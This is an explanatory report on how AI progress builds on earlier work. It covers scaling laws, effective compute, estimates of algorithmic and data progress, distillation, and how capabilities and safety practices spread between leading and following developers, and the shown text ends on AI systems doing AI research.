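# Cumulative progress in AI and the spread of capabilities and safety practices

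## What does it mean for AI progress to be cumulative?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is cumulative when each advance uses the results of earlier ones. A company that builds a language model today uses a network design that other researchers published, software that others wrote, data that others collected and cleaned, and often text that an earlier model produced. It adds its own improvements, and later developers may build on those, depending on how much of that work becomes available outside the company.

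The frontier is the highest level of capability that any developer has reached at a given date. Leaders are the developers at the frontier, followers are those that reach the same level later, and the lag is the time it takes them to do so. Diffusion is the spread of a capability or practice from the first developer that had it to others. These terms also apply to safety practices, which are the techniques, tests, rules and disclosures that developers adopt to reduce harm from their models. If one firm starts testing its models for dangerous capabilities and a second firm starts a year later, the lag is one year.

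### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and these weights make up most of the model's parameters. Large models have billions or trillions of parameters. In training, the network predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next word and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The average error is called the loss.

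This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Before it, teams do the laborious work of gathering text, filtering it and removing duplicates. In post-training, which follows, developers train the model further on chosen examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the answer to a maths problem. They then combine the model with filters, search tools and an interface to make a product.

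Compute, algorithms and data contribute to a model's performance in different ways. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. More compute allows a larger model and more training data. Algorithms are the network's design and the training procedure, and better ones reach the same performance with fewer operations. Most current models share one design, the transformer, which uses a mechanism called "attention" to pick out the parts of the input that matter most for the next step. Both the quality and the quantity of the data affect performance.

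Researchers often cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of better data. The research organisation Epoch AI argues in its *Gradient Updates* newsletter that much of what the field calls algorithmic progress may come from data. The term "algorithmic progress" therefore covers any improvement in methods or data that lowers the training compute needed for a given performance.

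### Scaling laws and effective compute

A scaling law is a regular relationship between the inputs to training and the performance that results. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives one for compute:

L = (K / C)^0.052

L is the loss, C is training compute and K is a constant. The exponent is small, so improvement takes a lot of compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.052, or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. A second fall of 11% requires another tenfold increase. The formula applies if the developer divides its compute well between model size and training length, and later work changed the recommended division. The argument relies on the general pattern that steady gains require steeply rising compute.

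Few users care about loss itself. To compare what models can do, researchers use benchmarks, standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 but beats it on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. However, test questions can leak into the training data and inflate scores, and a benchmark no longer separates models once most of them score near the top.

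Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods and data, so it puts gains from hardware and from methods on one scale. Suppose a developer finds a method that cuts the compute needed for any given loss to a third, and in the same year uses ten times as much compute. Its effective compute rises thirtyfold. By the formula above, its loss falls to 30^−0.052, or 0.84, of the old value, a drop of 16% compared with 11% from the extra compute alone. The developer could instead have matched its old performance with a third of the original compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls these two uses of the efficiency gain the performance effect (a better model for every budget) and the access effect (a given capability on a smaller budget).

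*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) builds the idea from two separate multipliers. If N is the number of parameters, D the amount of data and Y − Y₀ the number of years since a reference date, then

effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)),

where a and b are rates of progress that the researchers estimate from past models. A network of fixed size, trained on a fixed amount of text, thus performs like an ever larger network of the older kind, trained on ever more text. But efficiency in these equations depends only on the calendar, which means that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI, whose own author has made this assumption in earlier work, now calls it "clearly false". For a study of leaders and followers that is a serious defect, since differences in method between firms are part of what such a study needs to measure.

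Effective compute has other limits. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, illustrates one with a hypothetical innovation that cuts the compute needed by a factor of two for a small model and ten for a very large one. No single multiplier describes such a scale-dependent innovation. Its value grows with the compute used, so a developer with a small compute budget can fully understand it and still gain little. The paper adds that progress may be faster at reducing the compute needed for old capabilities than at producing new ones, and that effective compute does not distinguish the two. The compute savings help followers but do not advance the frontier, which requires new capabilities.

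### What a new model inherits

A developer might copy a published network design, train a new model on worked solutions that an existing model wrote, and run the training on a cluster twice the size of its last one. All three steps improve the new model, but they draw on the past in different ways.

A model's design is knowledge, so any number of developers can use it at once. A recent example is A.X K2, a large language model that is particularly strong in Korean and mathematics. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), its attention mechanism combines an indexer from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with a gating method from Qiu and colleagues. The model then uses only 2,048 positions at each step, or 1.6% of a text of 128,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), which greatly reduces computation on long documents. Both parts came from earlier published work. The developer added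 the combination and a smaller but better training mixture than it had used for the previous model, A.X K1.

Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an older and usually stronger model, the teacher. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, and DistilBERT needed so little only because BERT had already been trained. This exclusion is also one reason why effective compute works badly as a measure for distilled models. Distillation needs a teacher that already has the capability, so a developer cannot pass the frontier by distillation alone.

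The larger cluster is a different kind of input, because a developer has to buy or rent it, and an hour of chip time that one firm uses is not available to any other. Adding chips is not cumulative progress in itself, but the two are connected through scale-dependent innovations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that developers need to keep investing in compute to realize the efficiency gains from these innovations.

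### Accumulation across the field and inside a firm

The developer of A.X K2 drew on others' published research and on its own experience with A.X K1. These two sources have opposite consequences for developers that follow.

Suppose two developers have equal training compute, and one finds methods that triple its efficiency every year. If the methods become public at once, both developers have three times the effective compute after a year and remain level. If the first developer keeps them secret and the second finds nothing, the gap is threefold after one year and ninefold after two. To catch up at that point, the second must use nine times the training compute or discover the methods for itself. Shared progress, which is available to the whole field, therefore makes it easier to follow the leader, while proprietary progress, which one developer keeps to itself, makes catching up harder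 with each advance.

Bengio and colleagues describe how developers update existing models by training them further instead of repeating the full pre-training, so that capabilities "accumulate across successive training rounds" at less expense. A newcomer has no earlier rounds to build on. Companies also disclose little about their training data, and the leading ones have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. Outsiders who compare released models may therefore underestimate how far ahead a leader is.

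The boundary between the two stocks moves. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, with data up to late 2022, distinguishes four routes by which an advance reaches a second developer:

- open publication by its originators;
- replication, in which another team trains a model of the same design to nearly the same performance;
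- incremental research, in which a team makes a small change to an existing method and gets a result at least as good;
- multiple discovery, in which two teams arrive at the same idea independently.

Keeping one model secret does not close all of these channels. The study describes a "diffusion cascade", in which datasets, smaller models and software tools spread first and make it easier for others to reproduce a large model that its owner has not released. Leading firms also benefit from this shared work, because no single firm is likely to be first with every useful idea, and the leader can often apply other people's ideas at the largest scale.

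### What can spread, and to whom

Knowledge of a method is the easiest part to pass on, through a paper or a departing employee, but the recipient still needs chips, data and engineers. In its GPT-3 case studies, Rethink Priorities found that the main obstacle for most developers was compute, followed by engineering skill. Google and DeepMind had plenty of both but seem to have lacked the insight that such a model would be so useful. A public demonstration that something works can therefore help a well-funded rival as much as the details of how to do it.

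A trained model is a file of parameters. When a developer publishes that file, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it and train it further without paying for the original training. Running a model takes far fewer resources than building one. By one study's estimate, hundreds to thousands of people had the means to run a GPT-3-like model by themselves in 2022, when only companies with more than $10 million in capital, some of them in partnership with universities or states, appeared to have built one.

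A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it through a service. The developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access. But customers can still train another model on the outputs they receive, a process called distillation, so even access to a service can pass on part of a capability.

Safety techniques can spread through published papers, as other methods do. For example, Bengio and colleagues mention filtering training data to keep knowledge of biological threats out of a model. But a safety technique does not always spread with the capability it is meant to make safe. Filters that block dangerous requests are often separate programs in the provider's system, so someone who downloads only the model does not get them.

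Organisational rules are the hardest case to judge. A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer promises to restrict access to a model or strengthen security if a test shows that the model's dangerous capabilities have passed a certain threshold. A follower can copy the text in a week, but it takes much longer to acquire the staff to run the tests and the willingness to delay a product when a test goes badly. Bengio and colleagues report that existing frameworks differ in the risks they cover, in their thresholds and in the action that follows, and that evidence of their effect in practice is limited. A new framework on a company's website is therefore weak evidence that the practice has spread.

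The diffusion discussed so far is among developers, which is a separate process from adoption by users. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, with usage above half the population in some countries but probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A capability could reach all of these people even if only one company knew how to produce it. The two processes are connected because customers bring in revenue and attract investment, which pay for the next training run.

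### Why competition makes the question hard

An AI company that lacks a capability its rival sells will lose customers, and it knows exactly what to copy. This competition may well spread capabilities faster, but it also gives the leading company a reason to hide its methods.

The pressure on safety practices is less clear. Bengio and colleagues point out that a firm which delays a release for further testing risks losing its market to less cautious firms, and that much of the harm from AI falls on people who are neither its makers nor its customers. A follower may then copy the product but leave out the testing. A leader may also drop a safety practice if it finds that nobody has followed its example. This is usually called a race to the bottom, in which competitors progressively cut precautions to gain an advantage.

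Competition might help safety practices spread. Business customers may prefer a supplier whose models are reliable and hard to misuse, and buyers and regulators can come to expect one firm's practices from its rivals. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, and a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law. Competition could explain the voluntary measures, but so could public pressure, fear of regulation, or real concern about the risks.

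The evidence is also better for lags in capabilities than for lags in safety practices. Anyone with access to a follower's model can run it on a benchmark and find when a leader's model had the same score. For a safety practice inside a company, there is often little evidence beyond the company's own announcement.

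## How much does AI progress build on earlier work?

A researcher can find out how much a model builds on earlier work by listing its methods and tracing each one to the people who introduced it. Few companies describe their models in enough detail for this, but Meta and DeepSeek did for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the best open-weight models when they were released in 2024. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in these models and their direct predecessors.

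Companies introduced 29 of the 36 and universities the other seven. Twenty-four came wholly or partly from the United States and six from China. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 that Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3 and took the other 12 from elsewhere. The borrowed share may be higher, because developers cite their own work more readily than other people's. Some examples follow, with the compute that the originators used in their experiments.

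| Innovation | Purpose | Year | Originators | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into the pieces a model reads | 2015 | University, UK | 9 × 10^18 |
| Transformer | Basic network design | 2017 | Company, US | 4 × 10^19 |
| AdamW | Updates the parameters during training | 2017 | University, Germany | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| Rotary position embedding | Tells the model the order of the words | 2021 | Company, China | 9.6 × 10^19 |
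| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less memory | 2022 | University, US | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | Divide compute between model size and data | 2022 | Company, UK and US | 1.05 × 10^23 |
| Multi-head latent attention | Saves memory on long texts | 2024 | DeepSeek, China | 1.56 × 10^23 |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several words at once | 2024 | Company, US and France | 3.85 × 10^23 |

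The early experiments used little compute. The inventors of the Transformer trained every model in their paper on one machine with eight chips, while the experiments for multi-token prediction, seven years later, took nearly 10,000 times as many operations. If we exclude nine innovations that needed hardly any operations to test, the compute required has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), much faster than the price of compute has fallen. Even so, the experiments for about half of the innovations in the catalogue would have fitted within the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, so a team could often invent a useful method with far less compute than it takes to train a leading model.

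Barnett's figures cover only the experiments in the original papers. They omit failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and the earlier research on which each innovation drew. The catalogue also counts every innovation equally, whether it is the Transformer or a particular way of scheduling work across chips. To tell which innovations mattered, researchers have to measure how each one affected performance.

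### Measuring progress at a fixed level of performance

Researchers usually fix a level of performance and measure how far the compute needed to reach it has fallen. A method that cuts that compute to a third has a compute-equivalent gain of three.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reviews estimates of this progress, beginning with Hernandez and Brown (2020), who studied image recognition. They found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, a network from 2012, with one forty-fourth of the compute, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used the same definition of progress but pointed out that it fails when an older method levels off below the chosen score. The gain then has no finite value, because no amount of compute would bring the older method up to that score.

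For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put the rate of algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, or a factor of 22,000 over roughly a decade. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a 95% interval, recalculated with newer data, of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The 2024 paper's assumption that all developers have equally good methods adds to the uncertainty. Developers with the most compute often have the best methods too, so the statistical model can misattribute the effect of one to the other. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

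A simpler technique is to collect models that perform about equally well and draw a line through their training compute over time. It needs many models, because comparing only two can give an implausible rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved that much every month, it would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, every year.

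Part of the trouble is that benchmarks wear out within a year or two, which leaves few models that anyone can compare over a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting models and benchmarks on a single scale:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, using other models whose scores link the benchmarks.

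To get from capability to algorithmic progress, they assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where F is training compute, k is the return to additional compute and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Llama models. Within each generation Meta had used one recipe at several sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Capability at the frontier grew by 0.55 units a year in total, so on these numbers better methods and data supplied a little over half of the improvement.

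The estimate of six is fragile because it depends heavily on k. In the equation, a low k means that compute adds little capability, so methods account for more of the observed progress. The Llama 2 models imply a rate of four and the Llama 3.1 models a rate of 20. The researchers distrust the higher rate but had no good reason to discard it. Their full range is 1 to 50. The study is also not independent of the 2024 one, since Anson Ho led both.

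Epoch AI also questions whether the estimates are plausible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, which is well within the range of the estimates, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet their designs are not very different.

### Have a few large steps produced most of the gain?

The equation with k and b assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this assumption by training their own models.

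The researchers first tested the small refinements that developers have made to the Transformer since 2017. They took a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed, a test called an ablation. Rotary position embedding reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer formula inside each unit of the network reduced it by a factor of 1.17. The choice of schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, made less than 5% difference. The largest gains, factors of nearly two, came from moving the step that rescales signals between layers and from using a better algorithm to update the parameters.

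The gains did not multiply either. Separate measurements of four refinements predict a combined gain of a factor of 3.43, but when the team reversed all four at once, the difference was only a factor of 1.33. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than a real Model T because the parts do not fit. Multiplying the gains that individual papers report will therefore overstate progress. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found a larger combined gain of up to a factor of 3.5 from similar methods, also in small models, but both figures are far below 22,000.

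The MIT team then compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before it. They trained both at a range of sizes. At about 10^15 FLOP the Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient, and at about 3 × 10^16 it was 26 times more efficient. In a later revision of the paper, the fitted curves have the form

L − 1.9 = A × C^−α,

where L is the loss, C is now training compute and 1.9 is the loss that remains however good the model, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. To match an LSTM that used compute C, a Transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The saving thus grows in proportion to C^0.28. A Transformer without the later refinements has an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so those refinements hardly affect how the saving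 grows.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a method's gain is proportional to C^0.25 and equals 2 at 10^20 FLOP. At 10^24 FLOP, with 10,000 times the compute, the gain is 2 × 10,000^0.25, or 20. If a developer adopts the method at 10^20 FLOP and scales up to 10^24 over eight years, changing nothing else, an analyst who keeps comparing its models with the old method will see the gain rise by a third every year, although nobody has invented anything since the start. Another developer that stays at 10^20 FLOP gains only a factor of 2 from the same method. The first developer ends up with 10,000 times as much training compute as the second, but 100,000 times as much effective compute.

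The other large step in Gundlach's account corrected a mistake. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had recommended putting most of any extra compute into bigger models. With ten times the compute, developers were to use about 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Developers who built on the earlier paper had therefore adopted its error along with its insights. The error wasted little compute at the modest scales where researchers had derived the rule, but it wasted more as models grew.

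In the most-cited version of the paper, the total gain between 2017 and 2025 is a factor of 21,400. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of almost ten, which leaves about 2.5 for everything else. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 91% of the gain to these two large steps, measured as a share of the logarithm of the total, which is the usual way to divide up factors that multiply.

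These totals depend on extrapolating the LSTM results a millionfold, from experiments that stopped below 10^17 FLOP to about 10^23. The revision lowers the total for the period to 2023 from 6,930 to 3,360. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, that figure could range from 485 to 35,860. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, which researchers have worked on much less at scale. The division of the gain is more certain than the total, because the two large steps account for most of the gain in every variant the team tried.

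Sanderson and colleagues' analysis of the translation results in the original Transformer paper also gives some support to Gundlach's curves. The best earlier system for English to French had used 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, and the smaller Transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10^18, about 23 times less. A comparison of larger systems gave a factor of about 50. Gundlach's curves imply a factor of about 91 at the scale of the original Transformer, which is higher but of the same order of magnitude.

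Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates that if developers had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the improvement since the LSTM would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, and nearly all of it would still have come from the Transformer. Forethought thinks even this may understate the role of scale, because the MIT team assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, in which each word activates only part of the network. Later studies put that gain at 7-fold or 20-fold for training runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP and found that it keeps growing with compute.

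The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the starting point. The efficiency of a Transformer with mixture-of-experts rises by about 63% a year as compute grows when measured against LSTMs, but the same model shows no rise when measured against an ordinary Transformer, assuming a constant twofold gain. An annual rate of algorithmic progress is therefore a poor guide to how many new ideas developers have had.

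*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by a writer who says they have no experience training language models, estimates that core learning methods have improved perhaps tenfold since the Transformer, or 30% a year. The essay distinguishes this improvement from the large amount of engineering work that goes into making training run well on a particular set of chips. Developers must redo some of that work when the hardware changes, and its gains are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. It therefore helps each generation of models, but the gains don't compound from one generation to the next.

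The first objection to steady accumulation is therefore largely right, at least for pre-training. One invention and one correction explain most of the measured efficiency gain, and their effect grew because developers kept buying more compute. But efficiency per operation doesn't capture much of what the smaller innovations were meant to do. Nine of the 36 entries in Barnett's catalogue are ways of spreading training across many chips. They save few or no operations, but without such techniques nobody could have trained a Transformer at the scale where its advantage over the LSTM is largest.

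### Does better data explain the progress?

The second objection is that the estimates count better data as better methods. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the gains came from data, though he thinks algorithms have recently contributed more. His examples are reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention and Muon, a new algorithm for updating parameters. Epoch AI notes that developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often machine-written data, and that the market for such data is now large. Surge AI, one supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

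The MIT experiments cannot settle this, because they used the same text throughout. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, varied both the text and the training recipe. The researchers trained small models on combinations of publicly known recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, starting with GPT-2's recipe, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7.

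With both improvements together, efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Here too, the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains, which would be 44-fold. The annual rate is also about half the threefold figure from 2024. The researchers suggest several reasons, including that small models miss the gains that appear only at scale.

Another rough check comes from nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* splits this 600-fold saving into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from data. The essay presents this split only as a plausible guess, but data plays a larger role in it than learning methods, as in the experiment.

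It is doubtful that the same holds for leading models. A small model can absorb little text, so the quality of that text matters a great deal. A large model can absorb mediocre text too, and a developer that filters too strictly runs short of material and has to repeat it. Forethought mentions a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. The result also depends on the test. The Pile, a large collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the much smaller OpenWebText from 2019, probably because the benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have reversed the order.

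If data does account for most of the gain, progress is still cumulative, but part of what accumulates is data and methods for preparing it. Most of the collections in the experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and their makers improved on one another's methods of cleaning and filtering it. Machine-written text also builds on earlier work, because it takes an earlier model to write it. However, developers will eventually gain little from selecting from the same archive again. Companies now pay for expert-written data, which adds to the supply of training data but which rivals cannot download.

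### Reasoning and other post-training methods

Almost all of these estimates concern pre-training, so they leave out much of the improvement since late 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning after pre-training, but publish too little about the compute this takes for anyone to fit a trend.

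The available figures are rough. According to Epoch AI, Davidson and colleagues (2023) put the gain from single post-training techniques at between 5 and 30 times, mostly by back-of-the-envelope calculation. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute. Anthropic has given a rate of threefold a year without explaining it. Epoch AI's best guess for all of training, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Reasoning models also generate far more text for each answer, so higher running costs offset some of the saving in training.

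Post-training builds directly on earlier work because it starts with an existing model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. SemiAnalysis is an outside research firm, and OpenAI does not publish the details that would confirm these claims.

The quality of the base model also determines whether later training works at all, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds at a task. Beren attributes the method's recent success partly to language models becoming good enough to solve some problems by chance or habit, so that training could strengthen whatever had worked. He therefore credits part of that success to better data.

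Gains from reinforcement learning may therefore depend on scale, like those from the Transformer. Forethought considers this likely and cites studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than large ones, but it calls the evidence inconclusive. Nobody has measured the gain across a range of compute budgets, as Gundlach's team did for pre-training. Such an experiment would be hard to design because reinforcement learning comes last, after many choices about data and training have affected the model.

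## Is the accumulated knowledge shared or kept by the leading firms?

A firm with better private methods should get more out of the same amount of compute than its rivals. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looks for such differences in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The data include each model's training compute, release date, developer and score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. "Secret sauce" means whatever consistently gives one developer's models higher scores than other models from the same period that used the same compute.

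### Dividing performance between compute and methods

Their regression is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ c + δ + ν + ε,

where y is the score after a correction for guessing and c is training compute. The term δ is the same for every model released in the same period, so it measures shared progress. The term ν is the same for every model from one developer and measures its secret sauce. Whatever remains, ε, belongs to a single model and may reflect specialisation, fine-tuning or luck. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which suits a test where nobody can score below 0 or above 100%.

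The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. The researchers use this rate to convert the other terms into compute. δ rose by 0.69 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. That has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5.

Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Among models from the same major developer, one at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, after allowing for compute and release date. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and the developer explains 14%, while 47% remains unexplained.

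These figures describe differences among models of every size. To explain progress at the frontier, the researchers compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They then compared the first model to score 15% with the smallest later model from a major developer to reach that score. The table gives the contributions in log-odds.

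| Source of the change | Frontier: Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Small models: Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, more than enough to account for the whole improvement. The study attributes 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's to compute, which it summarises as 80–90%. In the second comparison, compute fell by a factor of 50, and shared and proprietary methods compensated in roughly equal parts.

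Proprietary methods matter more for small models partly because a tenfold saving in compute is a great advantage among firms that train models of similar size, but minor next to a 5,000-fold increase in compute. A developer that only wants to match an existing score can also use a better method entirely to shrink its model. Small models are cheap to train, so a firm can try many recipes, and unlike frontier models they can learn from a stronger model through distillation. The study found lower efficiency among developers of larger models, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

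### How far the result can be trusted

The frontier result depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not published the figure, so Mertens and colleagues used 10^27.6 FLOP, based on figures from the website lifearchitect.ai. If the true figure were ten times lower, the contribution of compute would fall by 0.8. The table's −1.3 for the individual model means that GPT-4.5 did worse than its estimated compute predicts, which could also happen if the estimate were too high.

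The researchers repeated the analysis without the lifearchitect.ai figures and again found that compute was the dominant factor. In this version, DeepSeek-V3 is the best model, with a listed compute of 10^25.8 FLOP. The study calculates compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and it counts all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so its actual training compute was about 18 times lower. With that correction, and the same β, extra compute explains only about 0.5 of the 1.8-point rise in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3. Most of the improvement would then come from better methods and data. The same error makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it is.

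The return to compute, β, is also uncertain. It is only 0.47 among the 61 larger models from major developers. With that group's coefficients, compute accounts for about 1.7 points of the 2.5-point gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, shared progress for 0.8, and the difference between the developers for 0.7. The individual-model term is again negative. Compute is still the largest factor, but it no longer accounts for the entire gain.

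The study also reveals little about the firms that people most often suspect of having secret methods. Its estimate for OpenAI is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, and those for Anthropic and xAI are about as imprecise, so the data are compatible with a very large advantage over small developers or with none. The estimates for Microsoft and Nvidia are much more precise, but part of these firms' advantage comes from teacher models, which the study counts as part of a developer's secret sauce. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models, and Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model of its own and training the result on that model's outputs. As with DistilBERT, the compute totals for the student models leave out the teachers' compute.

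The sample leaves out the ten reasoning models the researchers found, because the data do not cover the compute such models use when answering. When they are included, progress at the frontier depends less on scale, and reasoning models have become the norm since early 2025. The main result also comes from only one benchmark. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, compute remains the largest factor, but the shared gain rises to 11-fold and the spread within developers to 186-fold.

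The finding appears to conflict with another paper Neil Thompson co-wrote, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which credits the Transformer with most of the efficiency gain since 2017. They appear to differ because nearly every model in the newer sample is a Transformer, so the part of the Transformer's advantage that grows with scale appears in the regression as a return to compute. The gain requires both the method and the chips, so how to divide the credit between them is partly a matter of convention.

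Until early 2025, growth in compute was probably the largest single reason the best models improved, though its share was likely below 80–90%. The regression cannot show whether private knowledge was building up, because it gives each developer one fixed advantage for the whole period. If a firm moved further ahead of the field every year, the increase would be included in ε, along with everything else the equation does not explain.

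### What the laboratories no longer publish

Leading firms have become more secretive. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that companies now produce over 90% of notable models and that the most capable models are the least transparent. Developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. According to the technology site Analytics Drift, they released 80 of the previous year's 95 most notable models without training code, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI no longer disclose dataset size or training duration for their latest models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers' disclosures, fell from 58 to 40 in a year.

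These measures are only indirect evidence about methods. A company can hide the size of its dataset and still publish a new attention mechanism, and a training script may reveal little that a competent rival does not already know. Stanford HAI also reports that AI publications and open-source development kept growing. Shared knowledge is therefore still increasing, but it contains less about how to build the best models. For example, nobody outside OpenAI could compile a catalogue like Barnett's for GPT-5.

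Despite their secrecy, the leading firms had released models of similar quality by March 2026. Stanford HAI reports that in the Arena ranking, where people vote for the better of two answers, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The 22-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI means that people would prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time. Several firms must have found equally good methods, obtained them from one another or made up the difference with compute. The ranking covers only released models, and votes on everyday answers may not reveal differences on hard tasks.

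### AI systems as researchers

Secrecy about methods would matter more if a firm's own models found the methods, because the best research tool would then be private too. Anthropic has begun to measure how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

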